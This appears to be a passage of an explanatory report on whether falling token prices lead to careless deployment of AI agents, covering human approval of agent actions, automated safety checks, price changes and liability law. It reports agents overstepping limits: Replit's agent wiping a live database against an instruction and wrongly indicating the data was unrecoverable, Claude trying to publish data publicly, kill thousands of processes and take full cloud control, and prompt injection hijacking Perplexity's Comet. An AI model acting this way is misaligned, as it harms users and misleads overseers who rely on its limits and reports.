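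*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing agents thoroughly before using them costs too much for most deployers, because an agent can take a practically unlimited number of routes through a task. It concludes that people have to supervise agents while they run. Cheaper tokens would lower the cost of trial runs, but not the cost of the experts who write the tests and judge the results.

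### The weakness of human approval

People often supervise agents by approving their requests to act. Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked its user before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless approval, since most commands are safe. But 62 per cent of users had at some point turned the requests off or told the program to stop asking about commands.

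Anthropic then tested how well people review commands. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. It caught 800 of the 910 that testers had approved, or 88 per cent. The hypothetical team that went from 100 tasks to 180 needed a check that caught 66 per cent of what its hurried reviewers missed, so this one would have been more than enough. Adding the testers' reviews to the automated check would have stopped six more commands.

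That result may not apply in a hospital or a bank. Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most other experiments on oversight also use artificial tasks, a common weakness in the field. The planted commands were obviously dangerous, whereas a wrong dose or a payment to the wrong account can look routine. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approvals don't keep people safe, but points out that the automated check still let 11 per cent of the commands through. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

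People oversee agents better when they have something substantial to review. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presented before starting work, but only 3 per cent of its requests to approve single actions. This fits *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which recommends human decisions at a few points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is, and more freedom only for agents that have proved reliable.

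The automated check uses extra tokens, and in August Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for them. In this case, below-cost pricing subsidizes a safeguard. The pricing may also increase the amount of work agents do, since business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes. If the number of changes rises by that much, the average harm per change has to fall by at least a fifth to keep total harm from rising.

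Anthropic's figures from real use suggest a larger fall. Among sessions its safety systems flagged between May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

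### What went wrong in practice

The best-known accident with an agent happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit and posting about it publicly. The agent could change the application's live database as well as its code. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, but nothing in the software enforced that instruction. The agent ran a command that wiped the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

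The agent's output indicated that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it with Replit's rollback function. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. The company began separating agents' development databases from live ones and promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

Low prices don't explain what happened. Lemkin had run up more than $600 in charges beyond his $25 monthly plan in under four days, and he kept going because he found the product so useful. The missing safeguard was a basic separation that software companies had used for decades.

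Perplexity's Comet is a browser agent that can read web pages and act on them for its user. Staufer and colleagues found that it carries on without approval once it has started. In 2025, security researchers showed that instructions hidden in a web page could take control of Comet (prompt injection), and that a specially written web address could extract data from services connected to it. Both were demonstrations of potential harm. Perplexity has published research on defenses against such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet and no sandbox.

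Anthropic has described three near misses among its own staff in 2026, all of which auto mode stopped:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips.
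- An employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

None of these caused harm, and the agent then found a safer route or asked the user. Anthropic doesn't say whether tighter permissions would also have stopped them. Relying on one check with a known miss rate is risky when a single command could destroy that much work. Anthropic doesn't cite price as a factor in any of the three, and neither do Staufer and colleagues in what they report about Comet.

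These cases offer no evidence that price contributes to accidents, but investigations would probably miss its role if it did. Investigators look for the command that caused the accident and the permission that allowed it. They would have to look much further back to learn that a manager had used the agent because it was cheap, or had cut the reviewers' hours.

### Why incident counts can't give a rate

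*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a larger database of agent failures but warns against using its counts to get round this problem. Sources that publish more have more records in the database, and one independent research site supplies the largest share. Companies that disclose problems look worse than those that keep quiet. The database seldom records safeguards that work. It also counts a malware campaign with thousands of victims as one record, the same as an accident with one victim.

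*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters that an incident must pass through to reach an incident database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it, and the database then has to pick up the report. Sudden, dramatic harm to an articulate English speaker usually gets through, but harm from a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in another country usually doesn't. Incident databases would therefore be more likely to include an agent deleting a company's database than an agent making small errors in thousands of insurance claims.

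In the notation used earlier, the number of reported incidents is

*R = N × p × (1 − c) × d*

where *N*, *p* and *c* are again the number of actions, the error rate and the share of errors that safeguards catch, and *d* is the share of incidents that reach the database. Reports can double because safeguards catch less, but also because agents are doing twice as much or journalists have become more interested.

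Suppose a database receives 50 incident reports in one year and 100 in the next, while the number of agent actions grows fivefold. If one in ten incidents was reported in the first year, 500 took place. The table shows how much the second-year estimate depends on the share of incidents reported.

| Share reported in the second year | Actual incidents | Change in incidents per action |
|---|---|---|
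| 20% | 500 | −80% |
| 10% | 1,000 | −60% |
| 5% | 2,000 | −20% |
| 2% | 5,000 | +100% |

The same 100 reports could mean that agents have become five times safer or twice as dangerous.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents, compares an index of AI incidents with an index of use and finds that incidents have fallen relative to use. Some of the data comes from providers' own reports, which increase when providers get better at detecting misuse, so the true fall may be larger. But the paper also suggests that news coverage may be missing a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would produce an apparent fall even if agents were no safer.

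Comparisons between companies have the same flaw. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, links more of them to OpenAI than to any company that files with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. Both companies have enormous numbers of users, and the press follows both closely.

Providers could supply the missing count of actions, as Anthropic's sample of almost a million shows, but they would find it harder to supply the outcomes. Anthropic can't reliably connect a business customer's separate requests into one task, and it rarely learns what happened after the agent finished. The deployer knows what happened, what it paid and how many reviewers it had. Calculating a rate that could test the effect of price would therefore require records from both providers and deployers.

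## Do the price changes of 2025 and 2026 show that cheapness drives risky deployment?

The price changes of 2025 and 2026 don't show that cheap agents make companies reckless. From mid-2025, sellers of flat-rate plans made heavy use more expensive, and from July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic cut their metered prices steeply. Companies used more tokens throughout. But most of the cuts came with better models, and the main price indexes, which track tokens and dollars, don't measure how much freedom companies gave their agents or how carefully anyone checked them.

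### Flat-rate plans became less generous

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, changed its $20-a-month Pro plan on 16 June 2025. The plan had previously limited the number of requests. Cursor's *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes* explains that the new plan limited computing instead, and included at least $20 a month of agent use at the model providers' metered prices. Some subscribers ran up unexpected charges, and Cursor apologised and offered refunds for the period up to 4 July (Cursor, 2025).

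On the same day, Cursor removed its limit on the number of tool calls an agent could make per request. The two changes are probably connected. If a request is billed the same however long the agent runs, the seller loses money on long runs and has a reason to cap them. That reason goes away once subscribers pay for the computing they use. But the cap also limited how far an agent could go before its user had to step in, so bringing the price closer to cost removed a crude safeguard.

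Anthropic added weekly limits to its Claude plans the same year, and in April 2026 it moved the third-party agent tool OpenClaw from subscriptions to metered pricing. The code-hosting site GitHub (2026) then switched every plan for its Copilot coding assistant to usage-based billing on 1 June. Subscribers now get monthly credits, which they use up at each model's metered rate. Neowin's *It's official* (2026) reports that Copilot use had grown so quickly that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had paused new sign-ups for several individual plans.

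The transition was easier for companies than for individuals. According to VibeCodeHQ's *GitHub Copilot Is Replacing Premium Requests with AI Credits on June 1* (2026), a post on a small blog, business customers got $30 of credits per user per month from June to August instead of the standard $19, and enterprise customers got $70 instead of $39.

These changes all raised the price of heavy use while agents were spreading quickly. Anthropic's revenue still rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. If flat-rate discounts had been the main reason companies adopted agents, growth should have slowed as the discounts shrank.

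### Metered prices fell

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* covers an earlier cut, in November 2025. Anthropic then kept its Opus prices the same until September 2026, when it lowered them as part of a run of price cuts that OpenAI had begun in July.

The table shows the cost of the tokens in the average coding task from the engineer's log before and after each main price change. The rates come from the companies' pages and from timelines by Woolf and by Willison (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna*. The calculation assumes both companies charge 25 per cent extra for storing input. Luna is OpenAI's small, fast model, Sol is a larger one, and Fable is Anthropic's most expensive widely available model.

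| Date in 2026 | Change | Task before | Task after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, same model | 24 cents | 5 cents |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, same model | $1.18 | 93 cents |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5 to 5.1 | $2.31 | $1.37 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5 to 5.5 | $1.16 | 67 cents |
| 22 September | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol | 93 cents | 46 cents |
| 22 September | GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna | 5 cents | 2 cents |
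| 29 September | GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 cents | 34 cents |

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) confirms the 80 per cent cut to Luna and announces a 20 per cent cut to Terra, the mid-range model. It adds that work done with either model now uses less of a subscriber's allowance, so the cuts reached some flat-rate customers too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* confirms the last step, which halved the price of cached input and left the other rates unchanged.

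The price of cached input also matters for Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* lists prices 20 per cent below Opus 5's for new input and output and 60 per cent below for cached input, and estimates that typical work costs 40 per cent less. In the coding task, the new rates alone cut the cost by 42 per cent.

The cost of a task can also rise while the price list stays the same. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* notes that Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40 per cent more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same token prices.

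### Cheaper serving or thinner margins?

OpenAI says it could afford the July cuts because its models had become cheaper to run. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how the company's engineers used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite the software that runs the models on its chips, which helped reduce serving costs by 20 per cent. The engineers also improved speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. This increased the efficiency of token generation by more than 15 per cent.

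Even if both gains applied fully to every token, they would lower costs by only about 30 per cent. OpenAI says that sharing work better between chips also saved a dramatic amount, but gives no figure. On 30 July, Luna's price fell by 80 per cent while Sol's stayed the same, although Sol runs on the same improved software.

Competition explains that difference better than engineering does. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that price cuts often come months after a launch, but this one came after three weeks. It also reports that cheap open-weight models from China had put pressure on both American companies. Woolf observes that at its old price Luna would have done worse than the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost.

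OpenAI may have had another reason to price Luna low. Its engineers say demand is growing faster than its computing capacity, and a company short of chips gains when customers move routine work from a large model to a small one. The low price could free capacity for Sol even if Luna earns very little.

None of this shows whether the new prices are below serving cost, but the earlier margin estimates allow a rough test. Serving costs were between 15 and 55 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and computing for paying users was about 34 per cent of OpenAI's revenue in 2025. The table applies those shares to the price of the coding task on Opus 5 and on the GPT-5.6 models at launch, and shows how far serving costs must have fallen since then for the new price to cover them.

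| Model | Price of the task | Serving cost with no efficiency gains | Fall in cost needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67 cents | 17 to 64 cents | None |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 34 cents | 40 cents | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna after the cut | 4.7 cents | 8 cents | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.3 cents | 8 cents | 71% |

Anthropic would still cover its serving costs on Opus 5.5 if the model took as much computing as its predecessor, and it takes less, according to an Anthropic statement that Woolf quotes. OpenAI's reported savings would be more than enough to keep GPT-6.1 Sol's serving cost below its price. Luna is the most likely of the four to be priced below serving cost, because the savings OpenAI has quantified are too small to close the gap.

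The Luna rows, though, rest on the shaky assumption that Luna started with OpenAI's average margin. Its sudden 80 per cent price cut suggests that its margin was larger, in which case its costs need to fall less. GPT-6 Luna is also a new model and may be cheaper to run for reasons OpenAI hasn't described.

Temporary discounts are better evidence that a company is deliberately sacrificing profit, because a model doesn't become more expensive to run on a scheduled day. In August, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol for three months, and Google's prices for Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash will double on 1 January 2027. An OpenAI spokesperson called the GPT-6 prices permanent (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Anthropic introduced its mid-range Sonnet 5 at a temporary price in June and made that price permanent in August. Either its costs turned out lower than expected or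 it decided it couldn't raise the price because of competition.

Open-weight prices don't settle the question either. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million tokens of new input and $0.50 per million tokens of output. DeepSeek charges $0.15 and $0.60 for its V4.1 Flash model off-peak, and twice as much at peak times. If DeepSeek's off-peak price were close to its cost, OpenAI would need a more efficient model or a thinner margin to undercut it. But these are DeepSeek's own prices, not those of competing hosts, and *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Chinese developers are in a price war of their own.

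Competition probably determined when OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices, and lower costs made most of the cuts affordable. Willison notes that OpenAI released the GPT-6 models about an hour after Anthropic released Opus 5.5. A company can change a price in an hour, but it can't make a model cheaper to run that quickly.

### What the price indexes measure

Two indexes track what customers pay per token. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports that an index from the data company Silicon Data fell 54 per cent, from a peak of $2.07 per million tokens in late May to below $1 in October. The other, from the corporate spending platform Ramp, covers what businesses spend with OpenAI and Anthropic, and fell 48 per cent from its peak of $1.22 in late February.

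Both are averages, so they can fall even if no price changes. Customers may switch to cheaper models, or agents may do more of the work and send more cached input. At Opus 5.5 prices, a chatbot question with three tokens of new input for each token of output costs $8 per million tokens. The average coding task costs 51 cents per million tokens. If a company moved from chatbots to agents, its average price would fall by 94 per cent while its bill went up.

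Both effects are visible in the data. Silicon Data's index was already falling in June, before OpenAI's July cuts. Roytburg reports that the most advanced models' share of use by Ramp customers fell from about 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent in September. Steve Hou, Silicon Data's head of research, partly credits a move to open-weight models, but that move can't directly lower Ramp's index, which excludes those models. Only 3.6 per cent of businesses on Ramp used open-source or Chinese models.

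Token use kept rising, but Ramp found that businesses' total spending was flat in August and September. If use had been steady before the price cuts, flat spending would imply an elasticity of about 1. But use was already growing quickly, so the cuts can't have caused all of the increase. At Vercel, which passes developers' requests on to many models, average prices fell similarly but spending rose. Its customers build software and may respond differently from Ramp's wider mix of businesses.

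Switching to smaller models could affect safety even if the number of tasks stays the same. OpenAI recommends using Sol to plan a coding job and Luna to carry out well-specified parts of it. A deployer that gives Luna the whole job to save money may get more errors per action, which would raise *p* in the formula for expected harm without changing *N*. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, told Roytburg that companies were setting defaults to steer employees away from the most advanced models. Whether that raises or lowers the risk depends on which tasks move to other models, which a price index doesn't measure.

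### Six possible natural experiments

A natural experiment is an event that changes conditions for some people but not for similar people, so researchers can compare the two groups. Price changes can provide one if nothing else that affects the outcome changes at the same time.

| Price change | Possible comparison group | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Pro, June 2025 | Users of other code editors | Cursor removed its cap on tool calls |
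| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Users of other models | The model was much better at coding |
| OpenClaw, April 2026 | Subscribers who used Claude Code | Users could switch to another provider |
| GitHub Copilot, June 2026 | Annual subscribers, who switched later | Monthly subscribers could cancel for a refund |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, July 2026 | Users of GPT-5.6 Sol | The model stayed the same, but Sol got a faster mode |
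| Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Users who stayed on Opus 5 | The model was more capable and better behaved |

Opus 4.5 shows most clearly how hard it is to separate the effect of price from that of quality. Woolf dates the rapid growth of coding agents from November 2025, when the model was released. It was better than earlier Opus models and cost a third as much, so the growth could be due to its quality, its price or both.

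Accident rates after the release of Opus 5.5 are also hard to interpret because the model itself may be safer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model is much less likely than other recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go beyond its instructions. If accidents per task fell after September, the better model might be the reason, even if deployers had become more careless. Someone looking only at accidents could then conclude that a price cut had made agents safer.

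The Luna cut is a cleaner test because OpenAI changed the price of an existing model by a large amount in a day. In OpenAI's announcement, Replit's president, Michele Catasta, credited the cheap model with making possible products that the company hadn't expected to build for a long time. Replit's agent had deleted Jason Lemkin's database a year earlier. The remark supports the link between price and new uses, although OpenAI chose it for publicity and Catasta didn't describe the uses or their safeguards.

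OpenAI suggests Luna mostly for routine work, such as sorting customer messages and analysing large sets of documents. It also suggests using Luna to check work by writing tests and evaluating results. The price cut may therefore have added many low-stakes actions and some cheap safeguards, which would be consistent with the earlier finding that a lower token price matters most in work that needs little review.

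The Copilot change is the most promising for studying caution. Monthly subscribers began paying by the token on 1 June, but annual subscribers kept the old request-based billing until their term ended. So for several months, monthly subscribers had a reason to keep each agent run short, while annual subscribers could let an agent run longer within a single request at no extra charge.

### Other reasons to hurry

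Several other explanations for hasty deployment would hold even if tokens had cost the same throughout.

**Better models** are the explanation with the strongest evidence. Willison's price history shows that every version of Opus from 4.5 to 5 cost $5 per million tokens of new input and $25 per million tokens of output. Almost all of Anthropic's growth in the first nine months of 2026 therefore came while the token price of its main coding model stayed the same. Some of that growth could be a delayed response to the November price cut, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of customers' eventual response to a price change happens within about five and a half weeks. Kharazian also told Roytburg that businesses were willing to pay high prices, and the average price they paid rose when Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out.

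**Orders from management** can raise use and strain reviewers whatever tokens cost. The software company that He and colleagues studied aimed to double output and set no limit on tokens. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that an engineer on $500,000 a year should use $250,000 of tokens, and some employers ranked their staff by token use. Amazon and Meta dropped their rankings in May, two months before the Luna cut. If such pressure had been the main cause of careless use, checking should have improved at those two companies from the summer, even as tokens got cheaper.

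**Fear of falling behind** is harder to separate from price. An executive who expects a rival to automate first will accept less checking whether a task costs 67 cents or $6.70. One test would compare firms that pay the same prices but face different amounts of competition. If cheap tokens were responsible, a local monopoly such as a water company would loosen its safeguards about as much as a software startup doing similar work.

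Labour savings usually outweigh any change in the token price. Suppose an agent saves an hour of work worth $60 and uses 67 cents of tokens. Halving the token bill raises the net saving from $59.33 to $59.67, or about half a per cent. A company that deploys an agent without proper checks because it saves $60 would almost certainly have done so at the old price.

Weak liability affects checking more than the token price does. In the earlier worked example, a deployer that bore only a fifth of the harm cut its review time by about two thirds, while the token price had no effect on review time.

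Price could also have an effect. A manager is more likely to order everyone to use agents when agents are cheap, and lower prices let a company run a good model on far more tasks. But given these other explanations, careless deployment while prices were falling isn't evidence that the prices caused it.

### Do high-stakes deployers notice the price?

One objection is that hospitals, banks and similar deployers mostly pay metered prices and spend little on tokens compared with what they spend on staff. If so, heavily discounted subscriptions don't apply to them, and a price cut barely changes their decisions.

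The argument about costs is sound for typical tasks. In the earlier worked example, 67 cents of tokens made up only 2 per cent of a task's total cost, including review and remaining risk, and the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also found running costs negligible. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, argues in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that lower prices make more work worth doing, but even she says customers should judge the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, oversight and errors.

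It is weaker for long agent runs, where $20 of tokens would be 37 per cent of the total, and for companies that use agents very heavily. Roytburg reports that the top 1 per cent of firms on Ramp spend about $7,200 per employee per month on AI, or $86,400 a year, which is 33 times the engineer's metered bill. These firms provide about 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. They have a strong reason to notice a price cut, and they reduced their spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent in August.

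The claim about metered prices is plausible, but software teams are an important exception. They are more likely than hospital wards to use agents that are on discounted plans and have access to high-stakes systems, and are probably the most likely place to find such agents. Companies as well as hobbyists used flat-rate Copilot plans until June 2026, and a coding agent on a cheap subscription can reach a high-stakes system if the developer has access to one. Lemkin's agent, for example, ran on a $25 plan with extra charges and could delete a live database.

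The claim that below-cost pricing drives reckless use therefore fails for two reasons in the case of a bank that pays metered prices for Opus 5.5. The bank probably covers the cost of serving it, and its token bill is too small to affect its decision to deploy. The claim could fit much better for a startup whose developers run subscription agents on live systems.

### A study that would settle it

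A convincing study would compare similar deployers before and after a price change that affected only some of them, and measure their safeguards directly. GitHub should already have the records to run one, because its site stores both the billing and the history of each code change.

The study would measure the share of agent-written changes that developers merged without human review. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share rose from 30 to 31 per cent among monthly Copilot subscribers after June, and from 28 to 36 per cent among annual subscribers who kept the old billing. Subtracting one change from the other removes whatever affected both groups, such as better models:

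*effect of token billing = (31 − 30) − (36 − 28) = −7 percentage points*

Paying by the token would then have prevented seven unreviewed merges per hundred changes. That would be good evidence that cheap use weakens checking, while a result near zero would be evidence against it.

This method, called difference in differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. But annual subscribers may be more committed users whose habits were already changing faster. Comparing annual subscribers with one another would be fairer, because when each one switched depended mainly on when they had signed up. Someone whose term ended in July switched months before someone whose term ended in December.

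Human review is only one of the things to measure. Researchers would also want to know:

- how many actions agents took between human instructions
- whether agents could write to live systems, and whether backups existed
- how much deployers spent on automated checks
- how many serious errors reached users, and who bore the cost

People care most about errors, but detecting a change in how often they happen takes very large samples. In the review-team example, the chance of an accident rose from 0.18 to 0.53 per cent per task. A study would need about 4,500 tasks in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the chance rose only to 0.22 per cent, it would need almost 200,000 in each group. Accidents also tend to cluster within companies, so both samples would have to be larger still. Researchers could detect a change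 in review time or permissions much sooner.

A study of high-stakes work would need business customers such as hospitals or banks, not Copilot's individual subscribers. A provider could give a randomly chosen half of its business customers extra credits for three months and compare their safeguards with the other half's. Employers could run a similar test by giving randomly chosen teams different spending caps. Random assignment would control for other influences that affect both groups equally, including new models and fear of competitors.

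Google's doubling of Gemini Flash prices on 1 January 2027 offers a test in the opposite direction, since the models will stay the same. Deployers could record their agents' permissions and review times in December and again in the spring. Some will change models, but results from the rest would show whether more expensive tokens lead companies to supervise fewer tasks more closely or to spend less on human supervision.

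## Who pays when an agent causes harm?

The people an agent harms often bear much of the loss. New European rules make companies liable for defective software that injures people or damages their belongings, but not for lost money or damage to a business. American courts have ruled on what chatbots say and on hiring software, but have hardly begun to deal with agents that take actions. Insurers are excluding AI from some policies and selling others made for agents. Little public evidence shows how much a safeguard lowers the premium.

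### Harm as a second subsidy

An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Suppose an accounting firm uses an agent to file its clients' tax returns, with a 3 per cent chance each year of an accident that costs the clients $100,000. For $500 a year, the firm could have a person check the unusual returns, which would cut that chance to 2 per cent and prevent $1,000 of expected harm. But if the firm expects to pay only 30 per cent of any loss, the check saves it just $300, so it will refuse. The check would pay for itself only if the firm bore at least half the loss.

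Harm that the firm doesn't pay for works like a subsidy. Without the check, its clients bear an expected $2,100 of harm a year. If the agent used as many tokens as the engineer in the coding log, the firm's metered bill would be about $2,600 a year. Anthropic's 4 per cent shortfall against its total costs would then be worth about $105 to the firm, a twentieth of the harm to clients. At OpenAI's 2025 shortfall, the token subsidy would have been about $4,200, twice that harm.

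The token discount is the same whether or not the firm checks its returns, but the subsidy from passing harm on to clients is larger when it doesn't. The firm passes on $2,100 of harm a year without the check and $1,400 with it, so skipping the check increases that subsidy by $700 a year.

### What the firm owes

Liability law can remove this subsidy by making the firm compensate its clients. Under strict liability, the firm pays for every accident its agent causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies to AI a test of care called the Hand formula, from the 1947 American case *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* Under this formula, a firm is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent, such as a $500 safety check that would prevent an expected loss of $1,000.

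| What the firm expects to pay | Yearly cost without the check | Yearly cost with the check | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole loss, strict liability | $3,000 | $2,500 | Check |
| 30% of the loss, strict liability | $900 | $1,100 | No check |
| 30% of the loss, negligence rule | $900 | $500 | Check |

The last row differs because a careful firm owes nothing under a negligence rule, while under strict liability it still pays when accidents happen. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that the negligence rule therefore gives a firm a stronger incentive to take care. In the example, the firm would choose the check if it expected to pay as little as 17 per cent of a loss. But the rule works only if a court can tell how much care was due and how much the firm took, and clients still bear the losses from accidents that happen despite the check.

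*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that published incidents have made unauthorised, irreversible actions by agents a foreseeable kind of harm, even if nobody could foresee the exact accident. It therefore rejects the defence that nobody could have predicted what an agent would do. On this view, a responsible director can't approve an agent unless its authority is limited and can be revoked. This is a legal argument rather than a court ruling, but each well-publicised accident strengthens it.

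### Why it may pay less

Some firms are too small to pay what they owe. Shavell calls them judgment-proof. In his example, someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm treats the accident as a $30,000 loss, because nobody can collect the rest. If the accounting firm has only $30,000, this alone explains why it expects to pay 30 per cent. Raising the damages to $1 million wouldn't make it more careful. A large company could similarly limit its exposure by running a risky agent through a subsidiary with few assets.

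A rich company can also escape payment if its victims never sue. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call this the disappearing defendant problem in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. If 60 per cent of victims trace their loss to the agent and half of those win compensation, the company again expects to pay 30 per cent of their losses. Higher damages can help here, because about $333,000 per successful claim would bring the expected payment back to $100,000 per accident.

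Harm from an agent is hard to trace because several parties can contribute to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that places a harmful order 40 times before anyone reviews it. The seller's web page, the software that retrieved it, the model, the agent's permission to buy and the slow review all contributed. Dividing the blame requires a detailed record of each decision and action, which most of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index don't provide. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that the people behind an agent may be in another country or impossible to find. This is a bigger problem for anonymous agents online than for agents run by a known bank or hospital.

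Contracts can move the loss to someone else. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses. Providers can also limit what they owe deployers. If a provider's contract capped its liability at one year's fees, a common term in business software, the accounting firm could recover about $2,600 of a $100,000 loss caused by a faulty model. The cap gives the firm a reason to be careful but leaves the provider with little reason to fix the fault, even if the fix would cost less than the firm's precautions.

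Liability deters a company less when payment is delayed, even if the company eventually pays in full. Tax errors can take years to surface. If the firm discounts future costs by 10 per cent a year, preventing $1,000 of expected payments is worth about $620 today when the payments are five years away. When they are eight years away, it is worth about $470, less than the $500 cost of the check. By then, the manager who refused the check may have left, and a startup may have closed.

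### Liability in the European Union

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the European Union's product liability law to cover software. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. Victims must show that the product was defective and caused their damage, but not that the company was careless.

A company counts as a manufacturer if it develops an agent, sells one under its own name or builds one for its own use. The rules also cover agents that a company gives away in the course of business. A company that only uses an agent it bought is not a manufacturer, so claims against it depend on other laws.

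The directive compensates only people, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Accident involving a defective agent | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A wrong dose injures a patient | Yes |
| The agent deletes someone's family photos | Yes |
| The agent wipes a company's live database | No, because the data is for professional use |
| The agent sends someone's savings to the wrong account | No, because the person has only lost money |
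| The agent files a tax return wrongly and the client pays a penalty | No, for the same reason |

So the directive will give hospitals more reason to be cautious than banks or software companies. It would not have covered the SaaStr database that Replit's agent deleted. Victims in the last three rows may still have claims under a contract or national law.

For the damage it does cover, the directive deals with several of the problems above. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a claimant may have to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. It can't use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person, and when several companies are liable, the victim can recover the full amount from any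 of them. This helps the victim when a small developer has built its agent on a large provider's model, provided that model was defective.

The directive gives victims less protection when a company can't pay. It allows but doesn't require member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, and it doesn't require manufacturers to carry insurance. Companies also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Developers of new agents are likely to rely on this defence, although member states can restrict it.

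The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, was enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed one of the Socialists, Brando Benifei, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and how hard it is to divide responsibility between the companies that build an AI system and those that use it.

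Many of the AI Act's duties don't apply yet, however. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which include designing them so that people can oversee and override them. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, which the National Law Review notes were originally due to comply by 2 August 2026
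- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices

A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This exemption gives companies a reason, unrelated to token prices, to deploy before the deadline. The advantage may not last long, since developers often update agents, but that depends largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

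The delay also weakens the new liability rules. Under these rules, a court presumes that a product is defective if it doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Until the high-risk duties apply, claimants can't use a breach of them to trigger this presumption.

### American rulings

In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue the maker of screening software for discrimination, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense. The ruling means that a company that supplies automated decisions may be liable along with the employer that uses them, though the judge didn't find that the software had discriminated.

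In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of a chatbot app after a teenager's suicide. The parties later settled without a verdict.

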